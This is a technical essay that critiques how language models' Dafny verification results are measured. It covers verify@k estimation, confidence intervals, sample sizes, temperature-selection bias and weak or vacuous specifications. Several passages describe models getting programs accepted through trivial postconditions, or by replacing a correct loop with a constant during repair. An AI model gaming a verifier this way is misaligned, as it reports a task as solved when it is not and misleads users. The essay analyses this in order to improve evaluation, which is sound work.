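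A proof with two missing pieces is harder for a model to fix in a repair loop. Dafny's first error message would be about the postcondition. If the model then added the right invariant without the lemma, Dafny could accept the postcondition but would probably report that it couldn't prove the new invariant. The model would be most of the way to a proof, but the new error message wouldn't show that the last change had helped.

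## How success is counted and how certain the scores are

Erfan and colleagues report success rates to two decimal places, such as the 90.91% that Gemma 4-31B reached with repair. Each rate is a count out of 11 problems, so one problem changes it by 9.09 percentage points. Chance in a single attempt can decide whether a model solves a problem, and another random draw of 11 from the 60 problems might have been easier or harder.

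### The verify@k score

For a single problem, verify@k estimates the probability that Dafny accepts at least one of k independent attempts. A model's score is the average of these estimates over all problems. The measure suits verification because a user can request several programs and keep one that Dafny accepts.

The simplest method is to generate exactly k programs for each problem and count the problems with at least one accepted program. The result is correct on average but noisy, because each problem contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues proposed a steadier method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), for an equivalent score called pass@k that counts programs passing tests. The evaluator generates n programs per problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that succeed. For Dafny, the estimate is

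$$\text{verify@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The top is the number of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes nine programs for a problem and Dafny accepts two of them:

| k | Ways to choose k of the 9 programs | Choices with only failures | Estimate of verify@k |
|---|---|---|---|
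| 1 | 9 | 7 | 22% |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 58% |
| 5 | 126 | 21 | 83% |

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts in any given set of k all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The fraction averages over all such sets, so its expected value is also $(1-p)^k$. Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives estimates that are consistently too low. With the observed rate of 2/9, this method gives 53% for three attempts and 72% for five.

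*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the pass@k formula assumes the attempts are independent and n is reasonably large relative to k. A repair loop breaks independence because each program depends on the one before, so a whole loop has to count as one attempt. Extra attempts at a temperature of zero add no information.

### Separate runs for one, three and five attempts

Other researchers compute all their pass@k scores from one pool of programs. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) used 20 programs per problem to estimate pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5. Vempaty and colleagues used 10 per problem for pass@1 and pass@10. Scores from a single pool cannot fall as k rises, because a problem solved within three attempts is also solved within five.

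The scores of Erfan and colleagues sometimes fall as k rises in verify@k, because the scores for different k come from separate runs. Gemma, for example, drops from five problems at verify@3 to three at verify@5. Scores drop in 14 of the 70 combinations of model, temperature and prompt, and another 21 could not drop because they are zero throughout.

Separate runs are valid but waste information, because together they produced nine attempts per problem at each setting, enough to estimate all three scores from one pool (n = 9). The drops also suggest how noisy the scores are, since extra attempts should have raised them.

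*Don't Pass@k* (2025) finds that pass@k often gives unstable rankings with few attempts, and recommends estimating each model's chance of success on a single attempt instead. In this evaluation, Qwen 3.5-9B has the highest peak score with a signature, but it solved only 15 of 55 problem-temperature combinations on the first attempt, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.

### How precise is a score from 11 problems?

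A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from an experiment's results. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the model's true success rate, meaning its rate over a large population of similar problems. Erfan and colleagues give no intervals, but their counts are enough to calculate them.

The textbook formula relies on a normal approximation. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate on N problems, the interval is

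$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

For 10 successes out of 11, this runs from 74% to an impossible 108%. For 0 out of 11, it has no width at all, as if the model's failure on every future problem were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that such intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

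$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The extra terms pull the centre towards 50% and keep the interval between 0 and 100%. These are the results for some of the peak scores:

| Problems solved | Reported rate | 95% Wilson interval | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 11 | 90.91% | 62–98% | Gemma, description and repair |
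| 9 of 11 | 81.82% | 52–95% | GPT-OSS-120B, signature and repair |
| 8 of 11 | 72.73% | 43–90% | Qwen 3.5-9B, signature, five attempts |
| 7 of 11 | 63.64% | 35–85% | GPT-OSS-120B, signature, five attempts |
| 5 of 11 | 45.45% | 21–72% | GPT-OSS-20B, signature, five attempts |
| 0 of 11 | 0.00% | 0–26% | GPT-OSS-120B, description, five attempts |

If all success rates are assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian interval for 10 of 11 is also 62–98%. Erfan and colleagues describe Gemma's result as "near-perfect", but a model that fails on more than a third of such problems could also score 10 of 11. A model that solves one in four could score zero. Arawjo (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for small pass/fail tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, but built a statistics tool that reports nothing for fewer than 15 items.

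The intervals could be up to about 9% narrower if the results were only meant to apply to the 60 problems in NL2VC-60, because the 11 test problems are a sizeable share of that set. They are too narrow for conclusions about programming in general, because they account for random variation from sampling but not for the difference between popular contest problems and other programming work.

Pooling the models and temperatures doesn't solve the problem either. With a signature and five attempts, the pooled total is 168 successes out of 385. The interval would be 39–49% if those results were independent, but they cover the same 11 problems 35 times. In the extreme case, where every model always solved the same problems and failed the others, the 385 results would contain no more information than 11, and the interval would be 20–71%. The right interval lies between these two, and finding it requires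 the outcome for each problem. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped questions also fails on small tests, but a Bayesian model that included the groups worked well.

### How many problems would it take to compare two models?

Gemma's best result with repair was 10 problems and GPT-OSS-120B's was 9. Suppose those were their true success rates, 91% and 82%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of problems needed to detect such a difference:

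$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}\right]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The symbol ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same problems. If the models work on different problems, ρ is zero, and

$$N \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0826 + 0.1488)}{0.00826} \approx 220$$

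Each model would therefore need about 220 problems, 20 times as many as Erfan and colleagues used.

This number falls if both models get the same problems and the analysis compares their results problem by problem. Both models tend to solve the easy problems and fail the hard ones, so much of the chance variation from the choice of problems cancels out. Only problems that one model solves and the other doesn't affect the difference between their scores. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing the results cut the required number of problems by a median factor of 2.15, which would reduce 220 to about 100. In the most favorable case, Gemma would solve every problem that GPT-OSS-120B solved and a few more. The formula then gives 79 problems, which is still more than NL2VC-60 contains.

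The same formula gives the gaps that tests of various sizes can detect, shown below in percentage points for two models whose scores average 50%. The last column assumes that pairing helps as much as it did on Kotawala's leaderboard. The figures for 11 problems are only approximate.

| Number of problems | Detectable gap, different problems | Detectable gap, same problems, paired analysis |
|---|---|---|
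| 11 | 51 | 38 |
| 60 | 25 | 17 |
| 220 | 13 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 4 |

Running all 60 problems would be a large improvement, but it still couldn't rank models that score within a few points of each other. *BudgetBench* (2026), which tests memory strategies for language models, recommends at least 100 items per type of task for a ranking. Far larger tests have the same problem. Kotawala found that on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to detect reliably.

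### Reporting the best of five temperatures

The peak scores, each the best of five temperatures, are too high on average even if temperature has no effect. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of the 11 problems at every temperature. It would solve 5.5 on average, but the best of five runs would average 7.4, so a true rate of 50% would be reported as 67%. The bias is smaller when a model always solves some problems and never solves others, since those results don't vary between runs.

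The effect on the published results is large. These are the numbers of problems solved with a signature and five attempts:

| Model | Best temperature | Average of five temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 7 | 5.2 |
| Codestral-22B | 7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3.6-35B | 7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 5 | 4.0 |

Qwen 3.5-9B drops from first place to a tie for fourth. Across the seven models, the best score exceeds the average by 1.8 problems, or 16 percentage points. Some of this gap may be a real effect of temperature, but that effect can't be distinguished from luck using the published totals. Gemma's headline result is less vulnerable because it solved 10 problems at two temperatures and averaged 9 across all five, or 82%.

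Choosing the temperature on other problems would have avoided the bias, and Erfan and colleagues ran a preliminary tuning experiment. Its results favored temperatures from 0 to 0.4 for first answers, with or without a signature. But Qwen 3.5-9B solved its 8 problems at 0.8 and never solved more than 5 in the recommended range. If the team had fixed the temperature after tuning, this model would not have led the table.

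### Tuning on the test problems

Erfan and colleagues also used all 60 problems to develop their prompts, including the 11 on which they later reported results. They tuned the temperature on an unspecified subset of the same 60. When researchers keep the prompt wording that works best on a set of problems, some of its success may come from features of those problems, so its score on them can overstate how well it would work on new ones.

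The prompt wording probably adds little bias, because the printed templates are only a few lines long and contain no advice about particular algorithms. The temperature matters more because the team chose it separately for each model and prompt. Misu and colleagues risked a similar bias by tuning the temperature on 50 of their 178 test problems.

Setting some of the 60 problems aside for tuning would shrink an already small test set. Cross-validation would let the team test on all of them. The team could divide the problems into five groups of 12, choose the prompt and temperature on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group had been the test group. This would give 60 results, each obtained with settings chosen without using that problem.

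### Which differences are large enough?

The effect of the signature on GPT-OSS-120B is large enough to trust. With five attempts, the model solved no problems from the description alone and 6 or 7 with a signature, at every temperature. Since it solved none without a signature, every problem it solved with one was a gain, and the comparison doesn't require the outcomes for individual problems.

An exact version of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired pass/fail results, makes this precise. If the signature had no effect, each problem with different results under the two prompts would be equally likely to favor either prompt. The probability that all seven favor the same one is

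$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 1.6\%$$

With repair, the best result was nine to zero. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.4%, so chance is a poor explanation. However, a fault in the experiment's software could produce exactly this pattern, and no statistical test on the totals can rule out such a fault.

Most rankings of the models fail the same test. To get below the usual 5% threshold, a model must win on at least six problems and lose on none. Arawjo recommends a less strict variant, mid-p, which requires five wins and no losses. With a signature, the models' best scores range from 5 to 8 for five fresh attempts and from 5 to 9 for repair. No two models differ by more than four problems in either case, so none of those differences can pass, whatever the outcomes on individual problems. As *BudgetBench* notes, failing to detect a difference doesn't show that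 two systems are equal. GPT-OSS-120B may well be better than Qwen 3.5-9B, as its higher average suggests.

The main exception is Gemma's lead in repair from the description. Gemma solved 10 problems at its best temperatures, while five other models solved between 0 and 3 at theirs. Each of those five gaps passes the test even if the other model solved the one problem Gemma missed. The gap to Qwen 3 Coder, which solved 6, does not pass, although Gemma's total over all temperatures was more than three times Qwen's.

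Seven models also make 21 pairs, so a 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm on average even if all the models were equally good. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. A model would then need ten wins and no losses on the 11 problems. Only Gemma's ten-to-zero lead over GPT-OSS-120B meets this standard, and that lead depends on the zeros that might come from a software fault. With the correction, distinguishing a 91% success rate from an 82% one would take about 420 problems per model instead of 220.

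### A better use of the same number of runs

A stronger evaluation would cover all 60 problems, since more problems usually help more than repeated attempts at a few. If the chance of success on problem i is $p_i$, and a model makes n attempts at each of N problems, the variance of its average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{n}\right)$$

Extra attempts at the same problems reduce the error from chance variation between attempts, but not the error from testing a limited sample of problems. Suppose a model cannot solve half of the problems and has a 40% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. Nine attempts at each of 11 problems require 99 programs and give a standard error, the typical size of the error in the score, of 7.0 percentage points. Unlimited attempts at the same 11 problems would reduce it only to 6.0 points.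 One attempt at each of 60 problems requires 60 programs and gives a standard error of 5.2 points.

The evaluation would also publish the result of every attempt on every problem, including the program and Dafny's output. Erfan and colleagues say they provide the dataset and their pipeline, but the paper gives only totals. With the result of each attempt, anyone could calculate paired comparisons and intervals that allow for repeated use of the same problems, and check whether the errors in the log affected the scores.

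The researchers would fix the settings before the test, with one temperature per model and one rule for extracting the program from the model's answer. If they wanted to study temperature, they would report every setting and base the headline score on the one they had chosen in advance.

Finally, each method would get the same budget. Vempaty and colleagues report that their system, which generates ten samples per problem and repairs them, scored 7.79% on part of the *VeriContest* benchmark, while the same language model scored 1.88% with a single attempt. They do not treat the fourfold difference as a like-for-like comparison, because the budgets, repair and test software were different. For Dafny, a repair loop of up to 11 programs should be compared with 11 fresh attempts. Testing both methods on all 60 problems would take fewer runs than Erfan and colleagues have already logged.

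## Whether the proved specification matches the request

Testing all 60 problems would make the success rates of Erfan and colleagues more precise, but the rates would still measure only how often the verifier accepts a program. Dafny checks the program against the specification the model wrote, not against the natural-language request, so it may accept a program because the model solved the problem or because the specification requires very little.

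### Three specifications for one request

Suppose the request is to return the largest number in a non-empty list. These three methods have different specifications but the same wrong body, which always returns 0. The second follows an example from Vempaty and colleagues.

```dafny
method Max1(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
{ m := 0; }

method Max2(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
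  ensures m >= 0
{ m := 0; }

method Max3(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures m in a
{ m := 0; }
```

Dafny accepts `Max1` and `Max2`, although both return 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. `Max1` has no postcondition, so there is nothing to prove about its result. `Max2` promises only a non-negative number, and 0 is one. Dafny rejects `Max3`, whose postconditions require that no element is larger than m and that m is in the list. To satisfy them, the model has to write a real solution with its invariants:

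```dafny
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The postcondition of `Max2` is also too strong in one respect. The largest number in [−4, −2] is −2, so Dafny would reject the correct loop with `ensures m >= 0`. A model asked to repair the rejected program could get it accepted by replacing the loop with `m := 0`.

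Weak specifications are often harder to spot than this one. Without the line `m in a`, the third specification looks sensible but allows any number that is at least as large as every element. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a programming contest problem in which the two numbers in each pair must have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that they not both be even, so it accepted the pair (3, 6).

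Preconditions can also make the specification weaker than the request. If `Max3` began with `requires |a| == 1`, the body `m := a[0]` would satisfy both postconditions, but the proof would cover only lists with one element. If the precondition were contradictory, Dafny would accept any body, because no input could satisfy it.

### What a weak specification still proves

Even without a postcondition, Dafny has to rule out crashes and endless loops. This is trivial for the body `m := 0`, but for the loop above it means that the program cannot read past the end of the list or run forever, whatever list it receives, which no finite set of tests can establish. The proof would be useful even without a postcondition in software where a crash is the main danger.

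Successful verification in Dafny doesn't show that a program does what the user wanted. If a user asks for the largest number in an array `a`, and the model's loop updates the result `m` when `a[k] < m` instead of when `a[k] > m`, the program will return the smallest number. Dafny would still accept it if the model had also left out the postconditions and the invariant that no earlier element is larger than `m`.

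An incomplete postcondition can also be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) cites an experiment in which postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. A partial specification is a problem only if someone assumes the proof establishes more than it does, for example by counting the task as solved.

### Manual review and uDebug

Erfan and colleagues guarded against vacuous verification by manually reviewing the verified methods and running uDebug tests. uDebug supplies the correct outputs, so tests like these would expose `Max1` and `Max2`. The team describes how a model can return a constant that satisfies a weak postcondition, and how the tests reveal this.

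However, uDebug tests only the code, not the specification. If the correct loop had no postcondition, it would still pass every test and Dafny would accept it, but Dafny would have proved nothing about the result. The user would have only the tests as evidence that the result is correct, and they could get the same evidence for a Python program.

Only the manual review could catch this, and the paper gives no grading rules, number of reviewers or count of rejected methods. Manual grading can also be wrong. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 218 methods that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had written for Misu and colleagues. Human graders had called 185 of the specifications strong. For 19 of those, about 10%, *DafnyCert* found another program that met the same specification but gave a different answer. Misu and colleagues' 2024 counts of strong solutions are therefore probably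 a little too high, even though the team graded with some care.

It is also unclear whether the safeguards Erfan and colleagues used affected their scores. A heading in their paper mentions two measures, verify@k and functional@k, but they define only the first. Their tables give verification success rates for all three prompting methods, and they never report a functional@k score. But in discussing possible weaknesses, they write that all verified methods had to pass the uDebug tests. If they enforced that rule before counting successes, the published rates would already include functional testing, but their definition of verify@k requires only that Dafny accept the code.

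Gemma's 90.91% is therefore a verification rate, not a rate of functional correctness. The functional rate may be the same, but the results tables don't report it. There were only 11 problems, so if two of Gemma's ten verified programs gave wrong answers, the functional rate would be 73%.

### Accepted programs with nothing to prove about the result

Vempaty and colleagues measured the gap between Dafny accepting a program and the program's specification matching the request. They reproduced the system from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, a chatbot that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python without showing the user any Dafny. The model drafts a specification and explains it in plain language. Once the user agrees, the model writes the code and proof and repairs them until Dafny accepts the program. Dafny's compiler then translates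 the program into Python.

In that paper's main example, a postcondition requires the result to equal a recursive function that defines the desired sequence. The example in the system's prompt has no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues kept this prompt and had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each problem in three Python benchmarks.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
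| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of the accepted, with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of the accepted, with a postcondition that refers to the specification file | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The last row comes from a script that looks for an `ensures` clause naming a predicate or function from a separate specification file. It takes less than ten milliseconds per component because it only searches the text, without proving anything. This makes it an unreliable test of quality. `Max3` would fail because its complete postconditions are written directly in the method and don't refer to another definition. A method with `ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)` would pass even if the specification file defined `MaxCorrect` as always true. The 5.3% is therefore a better guide than the 1.9% to how many programs specified anything about their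 results, although some of those postconditions may be trivial too. Breen and colleagues' system, by comparison, rejects missing and trivially true postconditions wherever they occur.

Most of the code worked despite the missing postconditions. On HumanEval, 94.2% of the accepted programs without a postcondition passed the benchmark's tests, compared with 80.2% of the 86 programs that had one. The gap may come from which problems the model wrote postconditions for, and writing one probably didn't make the code worse. Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading the gap as cause and effect.

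Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed HumanEval+, a stricter set of tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 that Dafny had accepted (22%) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Python. The original prototype had trouble with this translation because Dafny represents some Python values with types that don't compare as equal to the originals.

These figures can't be used to estimate how often open-weight models leave out postconditions, because Vempaty and colleagues tested only one closed model, with a single prompt that was likely to make it omit them. In 2024, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition every time when the worked examples it was given included them. Vempaty and colleagues' experiment does show that a model can reach a 99% acceptance rate with hardly any postconditions. Erfan and colleagues didn't ask for a specification in either of their initial prompts, so their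 acceptance rates need the same check.

### When the specification exists but falls short

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which requires every component to pass the script's check for a reference to the specification file. VCG then translates the Dafny program into Rust, and hidden tests check the Rust version.

On a Rust version of MBPP, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed the hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on the LeetCode problems from *VeriContest*. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, since a program that provably meets a complete and correct specification should give the right answers. But the translation into Rust, the code that connects the components, or the tests themselves could also have caused failures, and Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many each caused.

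The 1,316 *VeriContest* programs that passed all had a machine-checked proof and had passed hidden tests, the same two kinds of evidence that Erfan and colleagues collected with Dafny and uDebug. When Vempaty and colleagues ran these programs through the benchmark's full evaluation, which also examines the specification, only 535 (41%) passed. Some of the other 781 may have had harmless faults, because the evaluation requires preconditions that match the reference exactly. Still, passing both a verifier and a test suite doesn't guarantee that a program's specification is good.

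### Running the specification on right and wrong outputs

*VeriContest* uses a tool called Post2Exe to turn each postcondition into a runnable test, which should accept every correct output and reject every wrong one.

For the maximum of [5, 3, 7], the right output is 7. Three wrong outputs are enough to tell most of the earlier specifications apart:

| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
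| None | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| m is at least 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| No element is larger than m | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| m is in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| No element is larger than m, and m is in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Specifications need to be scored both on accepting correct outputs and on rejecting wrong ones. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which scores specifications in a similar way, points out that the trivial postcondition `ensures true` gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second.

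The quality of the method depends on the wrong outputs. To produce them, *VeriContest* uses a language model to write five plausible but flawed versions of each reference program, a mutation tool to make small mechanical changes to the code, and a script to alter some correct outputs directly. The median problem has about 270 correct outputs and 2,610 wrong ones. Testing the benchmark's own reference specifications against these outputs revealed 60 incomplete postconditions among about 1,000 problems, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications. For example, one problem asks for the first and last position of a number, or −1 if the number is absent. Its postcondition did not exclude other negative positions, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8].

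The same tests give the best available figures on how well open-weight models write specifications, although for Rust and the Verus verifier. Each model had one attempt per problem, working from the description:

| Model | Correct code | Correct specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 97.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.3% | 3.7% |
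| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 at writing code but wrote correct specifications about a fifth as often. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6 nearly always failed at specifications, even though its code was usually right. The specifications were written in Verus, which is a niche language like Dafny, and those with invalid syntax scored zero, so part of the gap may reflect unfamiliar notation. The models might do better in Dafny. But if open-weight models lag most at writing specifications, a score that doesn't account for the specification will overstate their ability.

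Post2Exe can pass a weak postcondition that rejects every wrong output tested but would accept others. It can convert only 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, because a computer can't check a claim about all integers by trying each one, and people have to review the rest. Requests with several right answers are also hard to test, because an output that differs from the reference may still be correct. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that the benchmark's repository includes 61 further problems without test suites. The benchmark's makers left them out of the evaluation because judging the outputs takes a separate program for each problem.

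Dafny itself can do some of this testing without running anything. An assertion about the result of a call tests the method's specification and not its body:

```dafny
method TestMax()
{
  var m := Max3([5, 3, 7]);
  assert m == 7;
}
```

Dafny could prove this assertion from the specification of `Max3`, perhaps with a hint about the list's elements, but never from that of `Max1` or `Max2`. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* describes cases in which Dafny accepted a method body written by Claude Opus 4.5, but tests like this one then exposed a weak or wrong postcondition. It also adds tests that should fail, one at a time, and treats it as an error if Dafny accepts one. With this feedback, the model corrected all four programs whose preconditions were too weak or whose postconditions were too strong.

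Erfan and colleagues already had inputs and correct outputs from uDebug. With little extra work, they could have tested their models' specifications by turning a few short input-output pairs into assertions, although Z3 may fail to prove a true assertion about a complicated input.

### Proving that only one answer is possible

A benchmark without reference answers can still ask whether a specification pins down the result. Zeng, Che and colleagues do this in *VeriEquivBench* (2026). Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition. The specification allows at most one output for each input if, for every input x and all outputs y and y′,

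$$P(x) \land Q(x,y) \land Q(x,y') \;\Longrightarrow\; y = y'$$

If y and y′ both satisfy the full specification of the maximum, then y ≤ y′, because y is in the list and y′ is at least as large as every element. By the same argument, y′ ≤ y, so they are equal. The postcondition "at least 0" allows both 0 and 7, so the proof that the outputs are equal fails.

To check this automatically, a script picks an arbitrary output that meets the specification, calls the method and has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. Because Dafny can use only the method's specification, the proof succeeds only if the specification allows a single output for each input. Zeng and colleagues' equivalence score requires a program to pass both this check and ordinary verification.

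They tested models on new problems that a language model had composed from random combinations of programming topics, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 did best, earning the equivalence score on 2.65% of the problems, often by solving a simplified version of the task. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote syntactically correct Dafny for 73.8% of the problems but met the full requirements for none of them, though it solved 75.8% of an older set of textbook exercises. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B and Llama3-70B did worse than the closed models, especially at writing unambiguous specifications. These three are older than most of the models that Erfan and colleagues tested.

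A failed equivalence check doesn't prove that a specification is weak. A request such as "return the position of any matching element" has several right answers, so even a faithful specification fails the check. The check can also fail because the solver misses a proof that exists. Zeng and colleagues report a weak specification for a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array, because it didn't state that the array keeps its length. But Dafny arrays can't change length, so the specification was already adequate. The postcondition they added rules out nothing and was needed only for the checking script.

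Silva and colleagues improved the check by calling the method twice instead of using an arbitrary output, which preserves facts about the results that the original script loses. Of 587 specifications eventually found to be strong, their version automatically confirmed 515, while the original confirmed 453.

They also found a way to prove that a specification is weak. Their tool searches for a second program that meets the same specification and an input on which the two programs disagree. For example, one method counts the extra rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too long, and its postcondition is that the result is at least 0. The tool replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, so the specification was provably weak. This crude replacement of the body with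 default values exposed 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,323 of 3,910 specifications (85%) as weak. This is not an error rate for language models, because most of the methods came from *VeriEquivBench*, whose makers deliberately accepted incomplete specifications to get programs that verify. The tool's speed is more relevant here. It used 58 hours of processor time, or about 53 seconds per method. A similar check of the 4,082 accepted programs in Erfan and colleagues' log would take about 60 hours if those programs are no harder to process, and it would replace "several instances" with a number.

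Even a specification that allows only one answer can require the wrong one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the request was to count the ways of arranging players in a chess tournament. The model instead wrote an exact specification for the number of possible sets of match results, which is $2^{n-1}$ for n players, and a program that meets it.

To catch such cases, Zeng and colleagues have one language model translate the specification back into plain English and another compare the translation with the request. The second model rightly gave the tournament program only 5 points out of 100, but its printed explanation is about peaks and revenues at a ski resort. The explanation may belong to another example, or the model may have compared the wrong texts. Either way, the example is poor evidence that the comparison works.

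### Rebuilding each part from the others

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a description, a specification and code all agree with one another. It does this mostly by having GPT-4 rebuild one of the three from another and comparing the new version with the original.

| Check | Method of comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the code meet the specification? | Dafny's ordinary proof |
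| Write new code from the specification | Same outputs as the original code on five inputs |
| Write a new specification from the description | Dafny proves that the two specifications are equivalent |
| Write a new description from the specification | GPT-4 judges whether the two mean the same |
| Write new code from the description | Same outputs as the original code on five inputs |
| Write a new description from the code | GPT-4 judges whether the two mean the same |

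A program has to pass all six checks. Sun and colleagues tested this on 60 textbook programs and 240 faulty variants, all of which Dafny had accepted. With up to ten tries per check, the system accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs (87%) and none of the faulty ones.

Most of the filtering came from rebuilding the specification from the description and using Dafny to compare it with the original. When the researchers weakened only the specification, this check rejected all 60 variants. They had intended a different check, rebuilding the code from the specification, to catch incomplete specifications, but it rejected only 16. GPT-4 could apparently guess what the method was supposed to do from an incomplete specification.

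The system also found faults in six of the 33 worked examples it could handle, out of 50 that Misu and colleagues had written by hand. Five had preconditions that contradicted their descriptions, and one had a postcondition that was too weak.

The other 17 show how narrow the method is. Two had descriptions that allowed more than one answer, and 15 used helper functions or predicates, which most contest problems would need. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4 judged descriptions leniently, often overlooking missing or added information. Five test inputs may be enough for a textbook exercise, but not for an algorithm with many special cases.

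A model checking its own work may be a bigger problem. The faulty variants were altered versions of correct programs, so GPT-4 had a fair chance of rebuilding the right version and noticing the difference. But a model that misunderstands a request may make the same mistake when it rebuilds the specification, and all the parts will then agree. Checking with a different model would reduce this risk, though two models can misread an ambiguous sentence the same way.

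### Who decides what the request meant?

Sometimes the request itself is wrong. In a demonstration from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, the user asks for a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, but mistypes n−3 as n−4 in the formula. With the typo, the fourth term depends on a term that doesn't exist. The model quietly repairs the definition by adding a starting value, and the program verifies.

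The user found the mistake by reading the chatbot's plain-language summary, which mentioned the extra starting value. A comparison with the written request might have flagged that value as an addition, but it would not have caught the typo, because only the user knew which sequence they wanted.

An automated benchmark has no user to play that role, so it needs a reference specification instead. NL2VC-60 has one for every problem. Dafny could try to prove that each accepted specification implies the reference, as Shefer and colleagues required for HumanEval. *Re:Form* uses a similar comparison as a reward during training. The signature prompt would make this easier, because the model's method and the reference would have the same parameters.

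A person would still need to review any failed equivalence proof, since Dafny can fail to prove that two differently worded specifications are equivalent. The reference specifications would also need checking, because both the hand-written examples from 2024 and *VeriContest* contained faults. But Gemma solved only ten problems in its best result, and a person could read those ten specifications in an afternoon.

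## Results when the formal specification is supplied

Supplying the formal specification helps show why a model fails. If the model does much better on the same problems with the specification, writing specifications was holding it back. If it still fails, the difficulty is in the code or the proof.

### The Vericoding benchmark

*A benchmark for vericoding*, published in September 2025, contains the largest collection of tasks that supply a formal specification. "Vericoding" means generating verified code from such a specification. The researchers collected 3,029 specifications in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Their sources include Python exercises, the documentation of NumPy (a Python library for numerical work) and older verification benchmarks. They also wrote 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. For each task, they deleted the code and proof and kept the specification,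 which a language model had often translated from another language.

One of the large-number tasks is to add two numbers given as lists of binary digits, lowest digit first. With shorter names, it looks roughly like this:

```dafny
predicate Bits(v: seq<int>)
{ forall d :: d in v ==> d == 0 || d == 1 }

ghost function Value(v: seq<int>): int
{ if v == [] then 0 else v[0] + 2 * Value(v[1..]) }

method Add(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
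  requires Bits(a) && Bits(b)
  ensures Bits(r)
  ensures Value(r) == Value(a) + Value(b)
{
  // the model writes this part
}
```

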